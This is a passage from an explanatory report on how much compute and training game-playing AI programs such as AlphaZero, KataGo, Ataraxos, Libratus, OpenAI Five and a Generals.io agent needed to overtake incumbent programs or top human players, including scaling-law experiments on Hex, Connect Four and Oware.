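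Cutting a program's time to a tenth has about the same effect as running it on a machine ten times slower. AlphaZero's hardware would therefore need to have been, in some fair sense, more than ten times better than Stockfish's to overturn the chess result. Even the critics' estimates were much lower. In *Alphazero news* (Nay Lin Tun and mwyoung, 2018), a thread on a chess programming forum, mwyoung argued that AlphaZero's machine was equivalent to about 100 of Stockfish's processor cores, a little over twice as many as Stockfish had. In *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, the chess writer Albert Silver (2018) thought that even this exaggerated its power and compared a single TPU to a $1,200 graphics card.

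Stockfish still had no opening book in the main rematch. DeepMind gave it a strong one in a separate match, which AlphaZero also won by a large margin. AlphaZero won again from the opening positions used in the 2016 engine championship, though McGourty pointed out that it struggled as Black in those games. Many of these positions favour one side, so both programs lost more often than usual.

The objection about Stockfish's age was harder to settle. The main opponent was again Stockfish 8, from 2016. DeepMind also tested the newest development version as of January 2018, which was close to Stockfish 9, and got very similar results. But Stockfish 10 came out shortly before the paper, and mwyoung put it 112 points above Stockfish 8, more than twice AlphaZero's lead. Kai Laskos, another contributor to the discussion, studied the matches with an opening book and with championship openings and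 concluded that the published AlphaZero was probably a little weaker than Stockfish 10.

One can't simply subtract one lead from the other. Matthew Lai of the AlphaZero team warned elsewhere in the discussion (duncan, jp and colleagues, 2018) that a new version of an engine usually gains more against its own predecessor than against unrelated programs. Lai also said that AlphaZero had changed since the paper's experiments. The 52 points apply only to one version of each program, and both programs were changing.

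The dispute also affects the four-hour figure, though to a lesser extent. Even in 2018, Silver and colleagues based that figure on games played at a fixed one second per move, which again prevented Stockfish from managing its time. AlphaZero might have needed longer to overtake a better-configured Stockfish, but no more than about nine hours, because the version that won the rematch had trained for only that long. Passing Stockfish 8 under tournament conditions therefore took at most about 45,000 device-hours of self-play.

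DeepMind ran all of these matches internally, published about 200 of the games, and never released the program. Several forum members asked for the code so they could run their own tests. Lai replied that AlphaZero was too closely tied to Google's internal systems for a release to be worth the work, and that others could build their own version from the detailed pseudocode published with the paper.

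## How much computing power and data it takes

DeepMind's training runs show how much training one program took in each game, but not how much more a newcomer would need to win by a given margin. Estimating that requires a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts performance from compute, data or model size. Fitting one means training many systems of different sizes, which is too expensive in chess or Go for most researchers, so they have used smaller games.

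### The Hex experiments

Jones trained about 200 models with an AlphaZero-style program on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9 cells. The smallest network had one layer of one unit, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 units. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training and had them play one another, 1,024 games per pairing. All the training took about 500 hours of computing time on one type of gaming graphics card, equivalent to running a single card for three weeks.

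For each amount of compute, Jones took the best rating that any model had reached, with perfect play as zero. The resulting curve has the same shape on every board. It is flat at first, while the models play no better than at random. It then climbs in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and it flattens again at perfect play. On the straight part:

rating = 500 × log10(training compute) + constant

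Ten times more compute adds about 500 Elo points. The Elo rating reached with a given amount of compute also depends on the board and the method. Each added row lowers it by about 430 points, which takes about seven times more compute to make up. Perfect play on a 9×9 board therefore takes about 7^6, or 118,000, times as much compute as on a 3×3 board. Even so, the fastest model came within 50 points of perfect play on 9×9 after about three hours on one graphics card.

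If the same rule held all the way to a 19×19 board, that card would need nearly 100,000 years. This is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that perfect play on large boards is unlikely soon. But a newcomer only has to be better than the incumbent, which may itself be far from perfect.

Jones found no sudden jumps in performance as compute or board size increased. Curves fitted to the small boards also predicted the results on larger ones, and the predictions improved as Jones fitted the curves to more boards. A laboratory might therefore estimate how much compute a hard game requires by running smaller experiments on easier versions of it, although Jones cautions that the smoothness could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

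### What a lead costs with the same method

Suppose the incumbent is an AlphaZero-style program that took 10,000 device-hours to train, and a newcomer uses the same method. To lead by 100 Elo points on the Hex curve, the newcomer needs about 1.6 times as much compute (10^(100/500)), or about 16,000 device-hours. With twice the incumbent's compute, it would lead by about 150 points (500 × log10(2)) and should score 70% against the incumbent.

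Jones rounds this to two wins in three and offers a toy model that gives the same figure. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice its opponent's compute wins two-thirds of the time. Training in Hex may work somewhat like this, with more compute finding more strategies to choose from, but Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

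Extra compute improves play less in some other games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game in which players try to get five in a row and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. They repeated each training run six times with different random starting points. They also tested Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds. The table converts their fitted exponents into Elo points.

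| Game | Elo points from ten times the compute | Expected score with twice the compute | Compute needed for a 100-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 70% | 1.6 times |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 59% | 2.8 times |
| Oware | 150 | 56% | 4.7 times |

The Oware figures are the least certain, because the largest networks failed to train properly. Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex has a steeper curve. The cause may be the game itself, or that Jones made networks both deeper and wider while Neumann and Gros changed only the width.

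### What a better method changes

In all four games, a newcomer using the incumbent's method can buy a modest lead, but the incumbent's owner can buy it back the same way. A better method changes the constant in the formula, which moves the whole curve. If the new method reaches any given strength with *e* times less compute, and the newcomer has *r* times the incumbent's compute, its lead is:

D = slope × log10(r × e)

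A newcomer with a tenth of the incumbent's compute and the same method trails by 500 points on the Hex curve and scores about 5%. If its method is 50 times more efficient, r × e is 5, so it leads by about 350 points and scores 88%. On the flatter Connect Four curve, it leads by about 150 points and scores 71%. The incumbent would need five times its original training compute to catch up without changing its method.

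The formula assumes that the new curve runs parallel to the old one. If the new curve is steeper, the lead grows with compute. The incumbent may also have no training curve. The 2017 version of Stockfish used a handwritten evaluation function, so its developers could not have responded to AlphaZero simply by renting more chips for training.

### Exchanging training for search

A program can also become stronger by searching more during play. Jones varied the search tree of the trained 9×9 models from 1 to 512 positions per move. With each tenfold increase in training compute, a model could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to the minimum of one position. For example, a program that needed 480 positions per move would need only about 32 with ten times the training compute.

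Ten times more training and 15 times more search add very different amounts of compute. The extra training means paying for the equivalent of nine more training runs, while the extra search means a longer wait at each move. Extra search is usually much cheaper for a single match, but extra training may pay for itself in a program that millions of people will use.

More search improves even a strong program. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's open-source copy of AlphaZero for Go. Doubling the fully trained program's search still added about 200 Elo points. A newcomer that has trained for less time than the incumbent can therefore still win if its owner gives it enough hardware for the match.

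### How large the network should be

A laboratory with a fixed compute budget can train a large network for a short time or a small one for longer. Neumann and Gros measured how strength depends on each resource when the other is not the limit. In Connect Four, playing strength (the quantity whose logarithm gives the Elo rating) grew as the 0.88 power of the number of weights and the 0.55 power of compute. Setting the two equal gives the best size for a budget:

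best network size ∝ compute^(0.55 / 0.88) ≈ compute^0.62

Pentago gave almost the same exponent. With ten times more compute, the network should be about four times larger, and the rest of the increase should go into longer training. For the same amount of compute, a large network that stops training while it is still improving beats a small one trained until it levels off.

This rule implies that AlphaZero's networks were too small. Neumann and Gros estimate that DeepMind could have trained stronger programs with the same compute by using networks up to 100 times larger. They cite the long, nearly flat tails of the published training curves as one sign that the networks had run out of capacity. But the estimate extrapolates a rule found with tiny networks on simple games across many orders of magnitude, to a different type of network and much harder games. The Oware exponent, 0.49, also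 implies that AlphaZero's networks were too small, but by much less.

DeepMind may have had a good reason to keep its networks small. A larger network takes longer to evaluate each position, so the program searches fewer positions in the same time. When Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four programs equal computation per move, larger networks played better only up to a certain size.

Network size also affects how much data a program needs. At every stage, the larger networks played better than smaller ones that had trained on the same number of positions. This is a minor benefit in self-play because a program can always generate more games, but it could matter more for robots and other systems whose experience is slow to collect.

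### Where the curves bend

Scaling up can't improve a program beyond perfect play, and in some games it makes the program weaker before that point. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that in checkers and Oware, networks beyond a certain size became weaker as they grew. Perfect play didn't cause the decline in Oware, since different training settings produced stronger programs.

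In their earlier paper, they suspected the way the program encoded the Oware board. Their newer explanation is based on how often positions occur. In Connect Four and Pentago, players keep adding pieces, so late positions vary widely and each one is rare. Games of checkers and Oware end with a nearly empty board, and there are few such boards, so the same late positions recur often in the training data.

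The larger Oware networks predicted results better than the smaller ones in late positions but worse in the opening. The largest network's error on opening positions fell at first, then rose towards the end of training. This is a bad trade-off because even a simple search can handle most endings, while a mistake in the opening may decide the game. Neumann and Gros think the networks forget openings because the training targets for those positions keep changing as play improves, whereas the result of a nearly finished game is already settled.

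The forgetting is well documented in Oware, but its cause is still a hypothesis, and the evidence from checkers is weaker. Leaving late positions out of the training data doesn't fix the problem by itself. Chess and Go games usually end with many pieces on the board, so they may not have this problem. In Oware, though, a curve fitted to small networks would have overestimated how well a very large one performed.

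### The falling cost of a superhuman Go program

AlphaZero's Go run used 5,000 TPUs for 13 days. Facebook's copy, ELF OpenGo, was the first public test of the resources needed to repeat such a result. Tian and colleagues used 2,000 V100s, then Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU, to generate games and another eight to train the network. The program reached superhuman strength nine days into a run that lasted about 16 days and produced 20 million games. An earlier prototype, about 150 Elo points weaker than the final version, had already won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

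A year later, KataGo did slightly better with about 27 of the same GPUs. David Wu, who works at the trading firm Jane Street, began it as a personal project. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo started from random play and trained for 19 days on 4.2 million games. It then beat ELF OpenGo by 69 to 96 Elo points in three 400-game matches. KataGo trained for more days than ELF OpenGo but used about a fiftieth of the compute, 1.4 GPU-years compared with 74 for ELF OpenGo's final version.

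Wu estimates that KataGo was also at least ten times more efficient than Leela Zero, which volunteers trained on their own computers. Leela Zero took more than a year to reach the top level, according to Jane Street's blog post *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. The comparison is rough because bugs slowed the first part of Leela Zero's training, and games from ELF OpenGo's networks later helped it.

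KataGo's savings came from several modest improvements. Wu removed them one at a time in two-day training runs and measured how much longer the program took to reach the same rating without each one.

| Improvement | Extra training time without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point on the board | 1.65 times |
| Giving all parts of the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60 times |
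| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts for finishing games | 1.55 times |
| Searching deeply on only some of the moves | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's next move | 1.30 times |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then removing the wasted tries from the training target | 1.25 times |

The first improvement gets more information out of each game. AlphaZero learns only who won. If a player lost because of a misjudged corner, the network needs many games to learn that the corner was the problem. KataGo's network also predicts the final owner of each of the board's 361 points, so its largest prediction errors in that game are in the corner.

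Selective search resolves a conflict in training the network's two outputs, policy and value. The policy learns best from deep searches, because a shallow search rarely finds a better move than the network's first choice. The value output needs many finished games, but deep searches make games slow. KataGo therefore searches deeply on a random quarter of its moves, plays the rest quickly, and trains only on the positions it searched deeply. By the end of training, it searched an average of at most 400 positions per move, compared with ELF OpenGo's 1,600.

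The product of the six factors is about nine. Wu thinks this is too low, since several of the improvements were still becoming more useful when the two-day tests ended. KataGo also began with a small network and enlarged it in stages, so its early games took less computation. Some of the remaining difference from ELF OpenGo probably comes from engineering.

The two improvements that use knowledge of Go contributed a factor of about 2.6 to the ninefold saving. AlphaZero showed that a program can do without such knowledge, but leaving it out took much more computing power. A developer who only wants to overtake an incumbent in one game has no reason to exclude it.

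### KataGo's later runs and the newest measurements

Each new KataGo run needed less computing power to match the one before it. According to KataGo's training history, the first run, in February 2019, used up to 35 V100s for a week and became barely superhuman. The June run described above passed it in three and a half days. The third run, which began that December, passed the final June network in 12 to 14 days with the same number of GPUs.

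The third run lasted 157 days and used up to 46 GPUs at a time, or about 18 GPU-years. It used 13 times the compute of the June run, and the program also learned 1.5 to 2 times more efficiently. Its final network of the old size was 737 Elo points stronger than the June network. The gain was roughly 520 to 570 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, close to Jones's figure for Hex. The agreement may be partly luck, since the ratings come from games among KataGo's own networks and the smaller network could learn from games played by larger ones.

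After 117 days of the same run, a network twice as deep was 158 points stronger than the smaller one when both searched the same number of positions, but it took about twice as long per position. According to KataGo's current project site, doubling the speed adds 150 to 250 points, so at equal time the larger network would have had little or no advantage. By the end of the run the gap had grown to 274 points, probably enough to make up for the larger network's slower speed.

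Volunteers have continued the training since November 2020 and generated more than 106 million games, about 25 times as many as in the June 2019 run. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a study of KataGo's weaknesses, put the training behind the program's newest networks at the time at over 15,000 V100-days, against 513 for the June run. Passing the 2019 incumbent had come to require little computing power, but building the best program of the day again required a lot. In August 2026 the project began switching to transformers, the type of network behind language models. Its developers describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier ones.

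A single researcher can now compete with KataGo. The robotics researcher Eric Jang built a Go program in early 2026 with Anthropic's AI model Claude running the experiments, mostly on four machines with recent workstation GPUs. Jang reports in *AutoGo* that the best version wins 77% of its games against a network that KataGo adopted in April 2026, before KataGo switched to transformers. That is a lead of about 210 Elo points, but the lead may be smaller against other opponents, especially if some of the wins exploit KataGo's particular weaknesses.

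Eric Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that work which once took DeepMind a research team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented compute, and he credited AI coding tools. Those tools mainly save people's time, so much of the saving in compute must come from newer chips and from published methods such as KataGo's, which Jang also mentions.

AI coding tools have a larger effect on project time. *Frontier Coding Agents Can Now Implement an AlphaZero Self-Play Machine Learning Pipeline* (Baybar, jsherwood and Kaplan, April 2026) gave several AI models three hours to build an AlphaZero-style program for Connect Four without help. Some succeeded, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes produced a program with a higher rating than an existing Connect Four solver. Connect Four is a very small game and the method was already well known, so writing and debugging the program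 was most of the project. That work used to take a skilled person much longer than three hours.

### Faster hardware or better software

Training can get faster because chips improve or because methods do, and most comparisons across several years mix the two. The comparison between KataGo and ELF OpenGo is an exception. Both ran on V100 chips, so KataGo's 50-fold reduction in computation came entirely from better software.

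One way to separate software progress from hardware progress in chess is to run a modern engine at the speed of an old computer. The blog post *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) did this with Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero beat. Deep Blue needed 30 processors and 480 special chess chips to defeat Kasparov in 1997. According to the post, Stockfish 8 would have played equally well on a 486, an ordinary home-computer chip available in 1994.

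*Measuring hardware overhang* imitated slower machines by limiting the number of positions that Stockfish could search, rather than running it on an actual 486. Stockfish played about 10,000 games against faster copies of itself and older engines. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), puts Stockfish 8's resulting rating at about 3,400 on modern hardware and still about 3,000 at the speed of a 1997 home computer. The author concludes that better software was worth a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute, or about ten years of hardware progress.

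This probably overstates the software's performance somewhat, because the simulated machines had 1 GB of memory, while a typical 486 had 4 to 8 MB, according to a contributor to the forum thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*. Participants in the thread ran Stockfish on real machines of the period, and one estimated a rating of 2,900 to 2,950 for Stockfish 11 on a 75 MHz Pentium, which suggests that the simulation was not far off. Engines and people are rated on different lists, though, so "Kasparov's level" is only approximate.

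The reverse experiment gives an old engine modern hardware and measures how much extra compute it needs to catch up. This is difficult when the engines are far apart in strength. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) estimates that, at sensible time limits, an old engine might play up to 2,199 games against a modern Stockfish before getting its first draw. An alternative is to compare closer versions, such as Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, but the published gains are measured in matches against earlier versions, which inflates them.

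The two experiments may give different results, since a method may help only on computers above a certain speed. AlphaZero is an extreme example. Its network would have been far too slow to be useful on a 486, and nobody in 1994 could have generated the 44 million games it trained on.

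## Games with hidden information, chance and real-time play

Chess and Go players can see the whole board, but poker players hide their cards, and players of Stratego, a board wargame, hide the identities of their pieces. AlphaZero's method doesn't work in games with hidden information without major changes. For years, the programs that did work either worked only in games with few hidden possibilities or cost millions of dollars to train. In 2025, a Stratego program called Ataraxos beat the most successful human player after eleven days of training that cost less than $8,000.

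### Why hidden information is harder

Suppose Anna and Ben are playing for a pot of 2 chips. Anna has drawn a card that is equally likely to win or lose, and only she has seen it. She can give up or bet 2 chips. If she bets, Ben can fold, which gives her the pot, or call by putting in 2 chips himself, in which case her card determines who wins.

If Anna has a losing card, a bluff wins 2 chips when Ben folds and costs her 2 when he calls. If he calls with probability c, the bluff is worth:

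2(1 − c) − 2c = 2 − 4c

That ranges from +2 to −2 chips for the same card and the same pot. Ben's best reply depends in turn on how often Anna bluffs. Suppose she bets all her winning cards and a fraction b of her losing ones. A call gains Ben 4 chips against a bluff and loses 2 against a winning card, so his average gain from calling is (4b − 2)/(1 + b) chips. He should always call if she bluffs with more than half of her losing cards and always fold if she bluffs with fewer.

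The game's only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, is for Anna to bluff with exactly half of her losing cards and Ben to call half of her bets. Both players have to randomise. If Anna always bluffed or never did, for example, Ben could easily exploit her. One of the researchers behind Ataraxos told Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, "The more you bluff, the more your opponent expects it." In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent.

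In chess, every position has a move at least as good as any other, and a player loses nothing by choosing it every time. AlphaZero's network can therefore learn a single value for each position. Anna's losing card has no such value, because its worth depends on how often Ben calls, which depends on what he thinks she would do with other cards. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Ataraxos, identifies this dependence on other possible situations as the main difference between hidden-information games and games like chess and Go.

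One shortcut is to guess the hidden cards many times, solve each guess as if all the cards were visible, and average the results, but this relies on information the program won't have during play. Suppose a player can take a guaranteed prize of 0.8 or choose between two doors, one of which hides a prize of 1. Each guess specifies which door hides the prize, so the program values the doors option at 1. A real player has to pick a door blindly and gets 0.5 on average. The shortcut also gives the program no reason to bluff, since an opponent who can see all the cards can't be fooled.

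### How self-play goes round in circles

Self-play can also trap players in a cycle of strategies, as in the game of matching pennies. Two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. If the first player starts choosing heads too often, training teaches the second to choose tails. The first then learns to choose tails, the second switches to heads, and the cycle repeats.

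Let x be the amount by which the first player's probability of heads exceeds one half, and y the same for the second player. In a simplified version of self-play, each round of training changes them as follows:

new x = x + s(y − d·x)

new y = y − s(x + d·y)

Here s is the size of the update and d is the damping, a pull back towards random play. With s at 0.1 and no damping, the players spiral outwards, and after 200 rounds they are 2.7 times as far from equilibrium as when they started. With d at 0.2, they spiral inwards and end up at 5% of the original distance. But the same damping is too weak for larger updates, and with s at 0.5 the players spiral outwards again.

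Random play is the equilibrium in matching pennies but not in most games, where constant damping would leave a program playing too randomly. The damping therefore has to fade during training, and the updates have to shrink with it.

Another remedy is to average each player's strategies over time. The players in matching pennies keep circling, but each chooses heads about half the time over a full cycle, so their average strategies are close to the equilibrium even when their latest ones are not. The first programs to beat professional poker players relied on averaging.

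### Libratus and Pluribus

Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It learned by counterfactual regret minimisation, in which the program plays against itself and, for every situation, keeps a running total of how much more each alternative action would have won. It chooses actions in proportion to these totals, and its average strategy approaches an equilibrium.

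In January 2017 the poker program Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands, by about 15 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* puts the total computation at about 25 million processor-core hours on a supercomputer, of which about 6 million went into the main strategy and about 13 million into experiments and testing. Sandholm's previous program, Claudico, had lost a similar match in the spring of 2015. Going from losing to winning therefore took about 20 months, after more than a decade of academic work on computer poker.

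Pluribus, a 2019 program for six-player poker, came from the team that built Libratus. According to *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, its main strategy took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, and would have cost about $144 in the cloud. The main strategy of Libratus took nearly 500 times as much computation, even though its game was smaller. One reason is that Pluribus searched only a few moves ahead during play, while Libratus worked out later betting rounds to the end of the hand. Pluribus won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands against professionals.

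Both programs kept track of every hand a player might hold. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands, but Sokota and colleagues count more than 10^33 ways to arrange the pieces in Stratego. A program can't list all of those arrangements or work out a strategy for each.

### DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both, and the lower-ranked one usually leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the enemy's flag. A game can last hundreds of moves, and many pieces stay hidden until late in the game.

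DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego from scratch by self-play, as Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). To stop its strategies from circling during self-play, they penalised the program for moving away from a fixed reference strategy. Once training had settled, the resulting strategy became the new reference, and the process began again. DeepNash didn't look ahead during play, because tree search did not scale to so much hidden information.

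In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon. DeepMind (2022) announced that DeepNash had reached the top three of the site's all-time ranking. Sokota and colleagues give several reasons to discount this result. Most strong players had already left Gravon, which listed only 25 players in its final ranking for 2022. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know that they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly.

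DeepNash faced stronger players in a demonstration at the 2023 world championship. It won 19 games and lost 9, but it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met, so it had not overtaken the best humans.

### How Ataraxos learns

Ataraxos also learns from self-play, using two networks. The setup network arranges the 40 pieces one square at a time, and the move network then plays the game. Training makes moves more likely if they turned out better than the program predicted, and less likely if worse.

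Ataraxos starts training with strong damping and large updates, and reduces both as training proceeds. The damping pulls the move network towards a random player, which picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. Sokota and colleagues found that the program stayed weak if they reduced the damping too slowly, while reducing it too quickly made the program improve fast at first but then lose the variety in its play, stop learning and often become easy to exploit.

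Ataraxos also skips most of its training data. After each batch of games, it learns only from moves whose results differed greatly from its predictions. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster. The program also learned more from each game and ended up stronger, and the researchers don't yet know why.

### How Ataraxos guesses and searches

A third network, the belief network, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from everything the player has seen. It trains on self-play games, where the pieces' true identities are available as correct answers. The network fills in the pieces one by one, and each guess takes the previous ones into account. Repeating this produces many plausible boards without listing all 10^33 possible boards.

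Before each move, Ataraxos samples a set of these boards. It tries each candidate move on them, uses the move network to play both sides for up to 40 moves, and scores the final positions with the network's value estimates. Each candidate's average score indicates how well it is likely to do given what the player knows. Ataraxos then adjusts its move probabilities with one more damped update, like those in training but only for the current decision, and draws its move at random from the updated probabilities.

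The search takes about 1.3 seconds per move on one GPU and raises the program's rating from 2,095 to 2,218 Elo, a 123-point gain that predicts a 67% score against the version without search. The gain falls to about 50 points without the belief network's guesses. Removing the penalty for moving away from the trained strategy makes the program 360 points weaker than it is with no search, because the search then exploits tendencies of its own move network that other opponents don't share.

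Search added more than 2,000 points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. That gain isn't directly comparable with Ataraxos's, partly because randomised play compresses rating differences in Stratego. Even so, most of Ataraxos's strength seems to come from training rather than search.

### The match against Pim Niemeijer

The incumbent was Pim Niemeijer, a Dutch player with four world championships and more than 600 weeks at the top of the ranking. He played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks, for $1,000 plus $100 per win and $50 per draw. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Its score of 85% corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points, although 20 games are too few to estimate the lead precisely.

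The conditions favoured Niemeijer, who knew the program would not adapt and could study its weaknesses between games. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had worked on DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos. All 20 games are public in AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*. At the world championship in August 2025, Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

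Ataraxos and DeepNash never played each other. Sokota's team asked for a match and offered to build the software for it, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. The two systems therefore have to be compared by their results against people. Niemeijer beat DeepNash in 2023 and lost heavily to Ataraxos, which strongly suggests that Ataraxos is better. It doesn't prove that Ataraxos would win a direct match, because results among three players aren't always transitive.

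The same general design also worked in other games. In Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side, the program scored 55% against Niemeijer over 50 games without search, and 67% with search, even though Niemeijer had by then seen many of its setups. Other versions set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best existing programs at the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*.

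### What Ataraxos cost

The main training run used 16 H100s, Nvidia data-centre GPUs, for a week. Training the belief network took another four of them for four days. In total:

16 × 168 + 4 × 96 = 3,072 GPU-hours

At less than $8,000, that works out at no more than about $2.60 per GPU-hour, a plausible rental price in 2025.

DeepNash trained on 1,024 TPU nodes. One of its developers told Sokota's team from memory that training took two to three months, or about 1.5 to 2.2 million node-hours. Sokota and colleagues estimate that this would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices, roughly 500 times as much as training Ataraxos.

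Part of that difference comes from newer hardware. An H100 has about eight times the peak speed of the TPUs that DeepNash used, and it rents for a similar price. Dividing 500 by eight leaves a factor of about 60 for better methods and software. The number of games points the same way. DeepNash played 5.5 billion games in training and Ataraxos 163 million, about 34 times fewer. (Sokota and colleagues round this to 30.)

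Ataraxos also depended on a fast simulator, which the team wrote to run entirely on GPUs with a target of about ten million board updates per second. Sokota and colleagues claim practical uses only for problems that can be simulated quickly and accurately.

The eleven days of training were only the last part of the project. Sokota and others published the method behind the damped updates in 2023 and the idea behind the search in 2024, so the work took at least two years. *Nature* published the finished paper on September 30, 2026.

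### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

In real-time strategy games, players act simultaneously and continuously, often thousands of times in a game, and see only the parts of the map near their own units. Two large projects tackled such games in 2019.

In August 2017, OpenAI showed a program that played a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Its later system, OpenAI Five, controlled a team of five characters. It lost to two professional teams in August 2018, then beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none in April 2019. The game against OG was somewhat simplified, with 17 characters to choose from instead of 117. According to OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, training took ten months and used up to 1,536 GPUs for learning and many thousands of processor cores to run the games.

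During those ten months, OpenAI kept changing the program and carried its training over from one version to the next. Once the design was final, OpenAI trained a new copy from scratch in two months, with about a fifth of the computation. The new copy beat the champion version in 98% of their games.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, began by imitating human games. It then trained in a league that included agents whose role was to find weaknesses in the others. The league was meant to keep the program from cycling through the same strategies, by making it beat many different opponents instead of only the latest one. DeepMind's *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports 44 days of training with 32 TPUs for each agent. With 12 agents training at a time, that comes to about 400,000 TPU-hours.

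AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on StarCraft II's official European server, but this did not show that it could beat the best professionals. It reached that rank about three years after DeepMind and the game's publisher announced the project in November 2016.

### The Generals.io agent

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an AI that reached the top of a smaller real-time game without a league, human games or hand-designed rewards. In Generals.io, two players spread armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base. Each sees only their own cells and the cells next to them, though a public scoreboard shows each side's total land and army. Both players move every half second.

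The agent played against its current self and received a reward only for winning. At first it learned nothing, because random players almost never find the enemy base on a full-sized map. The team therefore started with the bases two to six cells apart and moved them further apart in stages as the agent improved. A bonus for varied play kept the agent from settling too early on a narrow strategy.

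The version that played in public used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. For most of the training, this averaged version was about 65 Elo points stronger than the latest one. Straka and colleagues suggest that the average preserves responses to strategies that no longer appear in training. If so, it gives some of the benefit that averaging has in poker, with almost no extra computation.

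Training took seven days on four GPUs, or 672 GPU-hours. The agent then led the game's public ranking in all ten weekly tables over two months and won 82.5% of its rated games. Against Mithraaaa, whom the community considers the best player ever, it won 189 games and lost 67. It beat shimatetsu, the other top-rated human, 32–18. The smaller sample makes this result less certain, and the 95% lower bound on the agent's chance of winning a game is 51%.

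A half-second limit suits a computer better than a person, and the agent doesn't get tired. A slower version of the game might have produced closer matches. But human players have trained for this pace, and the agent also beat Human.exe, the strongest program with hand-written rules, in all 13 of their rated games.

Two of the researchers had built an earlier agent, described in 2025, that learned from expert games, hand-designed rewards and a small population of opponents. It reached the top 25. The new agent won 22 of 23 games against it, and its only loss came from a connection failure. A much faster simulator, which can run about 40 million game turns per second on one GPU, probably helped make the simpler method practical.

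### Slay the Spire: chance without an opponent

Chance is easier to handle than hidden information held by an opponent, because a program can average over the possible dice rolls or card draws, and a best move still exists. A single-player game also has no opponent who could be bluffed or could exploit a predictable choice. AlphaZero's method therefore needs fewer changes.

Slay the Spire is a single-player game in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting a series of enemies. *Amber Eye*, by the pseudonymous programmer 8e9f, describes a program of the same name that learned the game with AlphaZero-style training on one desktop computer. The program began with almost no knowledge of the game and played about 13.8 million games in a month. It then won 90 of 100 games with one of the game's characters at the highest difficulty, without access to the hidden numbers that determine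 future random events.

8e9f describes this as approaching top-level play, so Amber Eye hasn't clearly overtaken the best humans. Amber Eye also searches up to 262,000 positions per move, which takes 30 to 60 minutes per game. General-purpose AI models do much worse. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that they win at most 20% of games at the hardest setting, although the test conditions may differ from 8e9f's.

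### Training times compared

Most published times in these games cover the whole training run, so the programs may have overtaken the incumbent before training ended. Incumbents also vary greatly in strength. Dota 2 has professional teams and large prizes, while Generals.io has a few thousand active players, and its best players are probably further from the best possible play.

| Game and program | Incumbent | Hardware | Training time | Result |
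|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player poker: Libratus, 2017 | Leading professionals | Supercomputer | 6 million core-hours for the main strategy | Won over 120,000 hands |
| Six-player poker: Pluribus, 2019 | Leading professionals | One 64-core server | 8 days | Won over 10,000 hands |
| Dota 2: OpenAI Five, 2019 | World champions OG | Up to 1,536 GPUs, plus processors | 10 months | Won 2–0 in a simplified game |
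| StarCraft II: AlphaStar, 2019 | Best professionals | 32 TPUs for each of 12 agents | 44 days | Above 99.8% of ranked players; did not pass the incumbent |
| Stratego: DeepNash, 2022 | Best human players | 1,024 TPU nodes | 2–3 months | Did not pass the incumbent |
| Stratego: Ataraxos, 2025 | Pim Niemeijer | 16 GPUs, then 4 | 7 days, then 4 days | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws |
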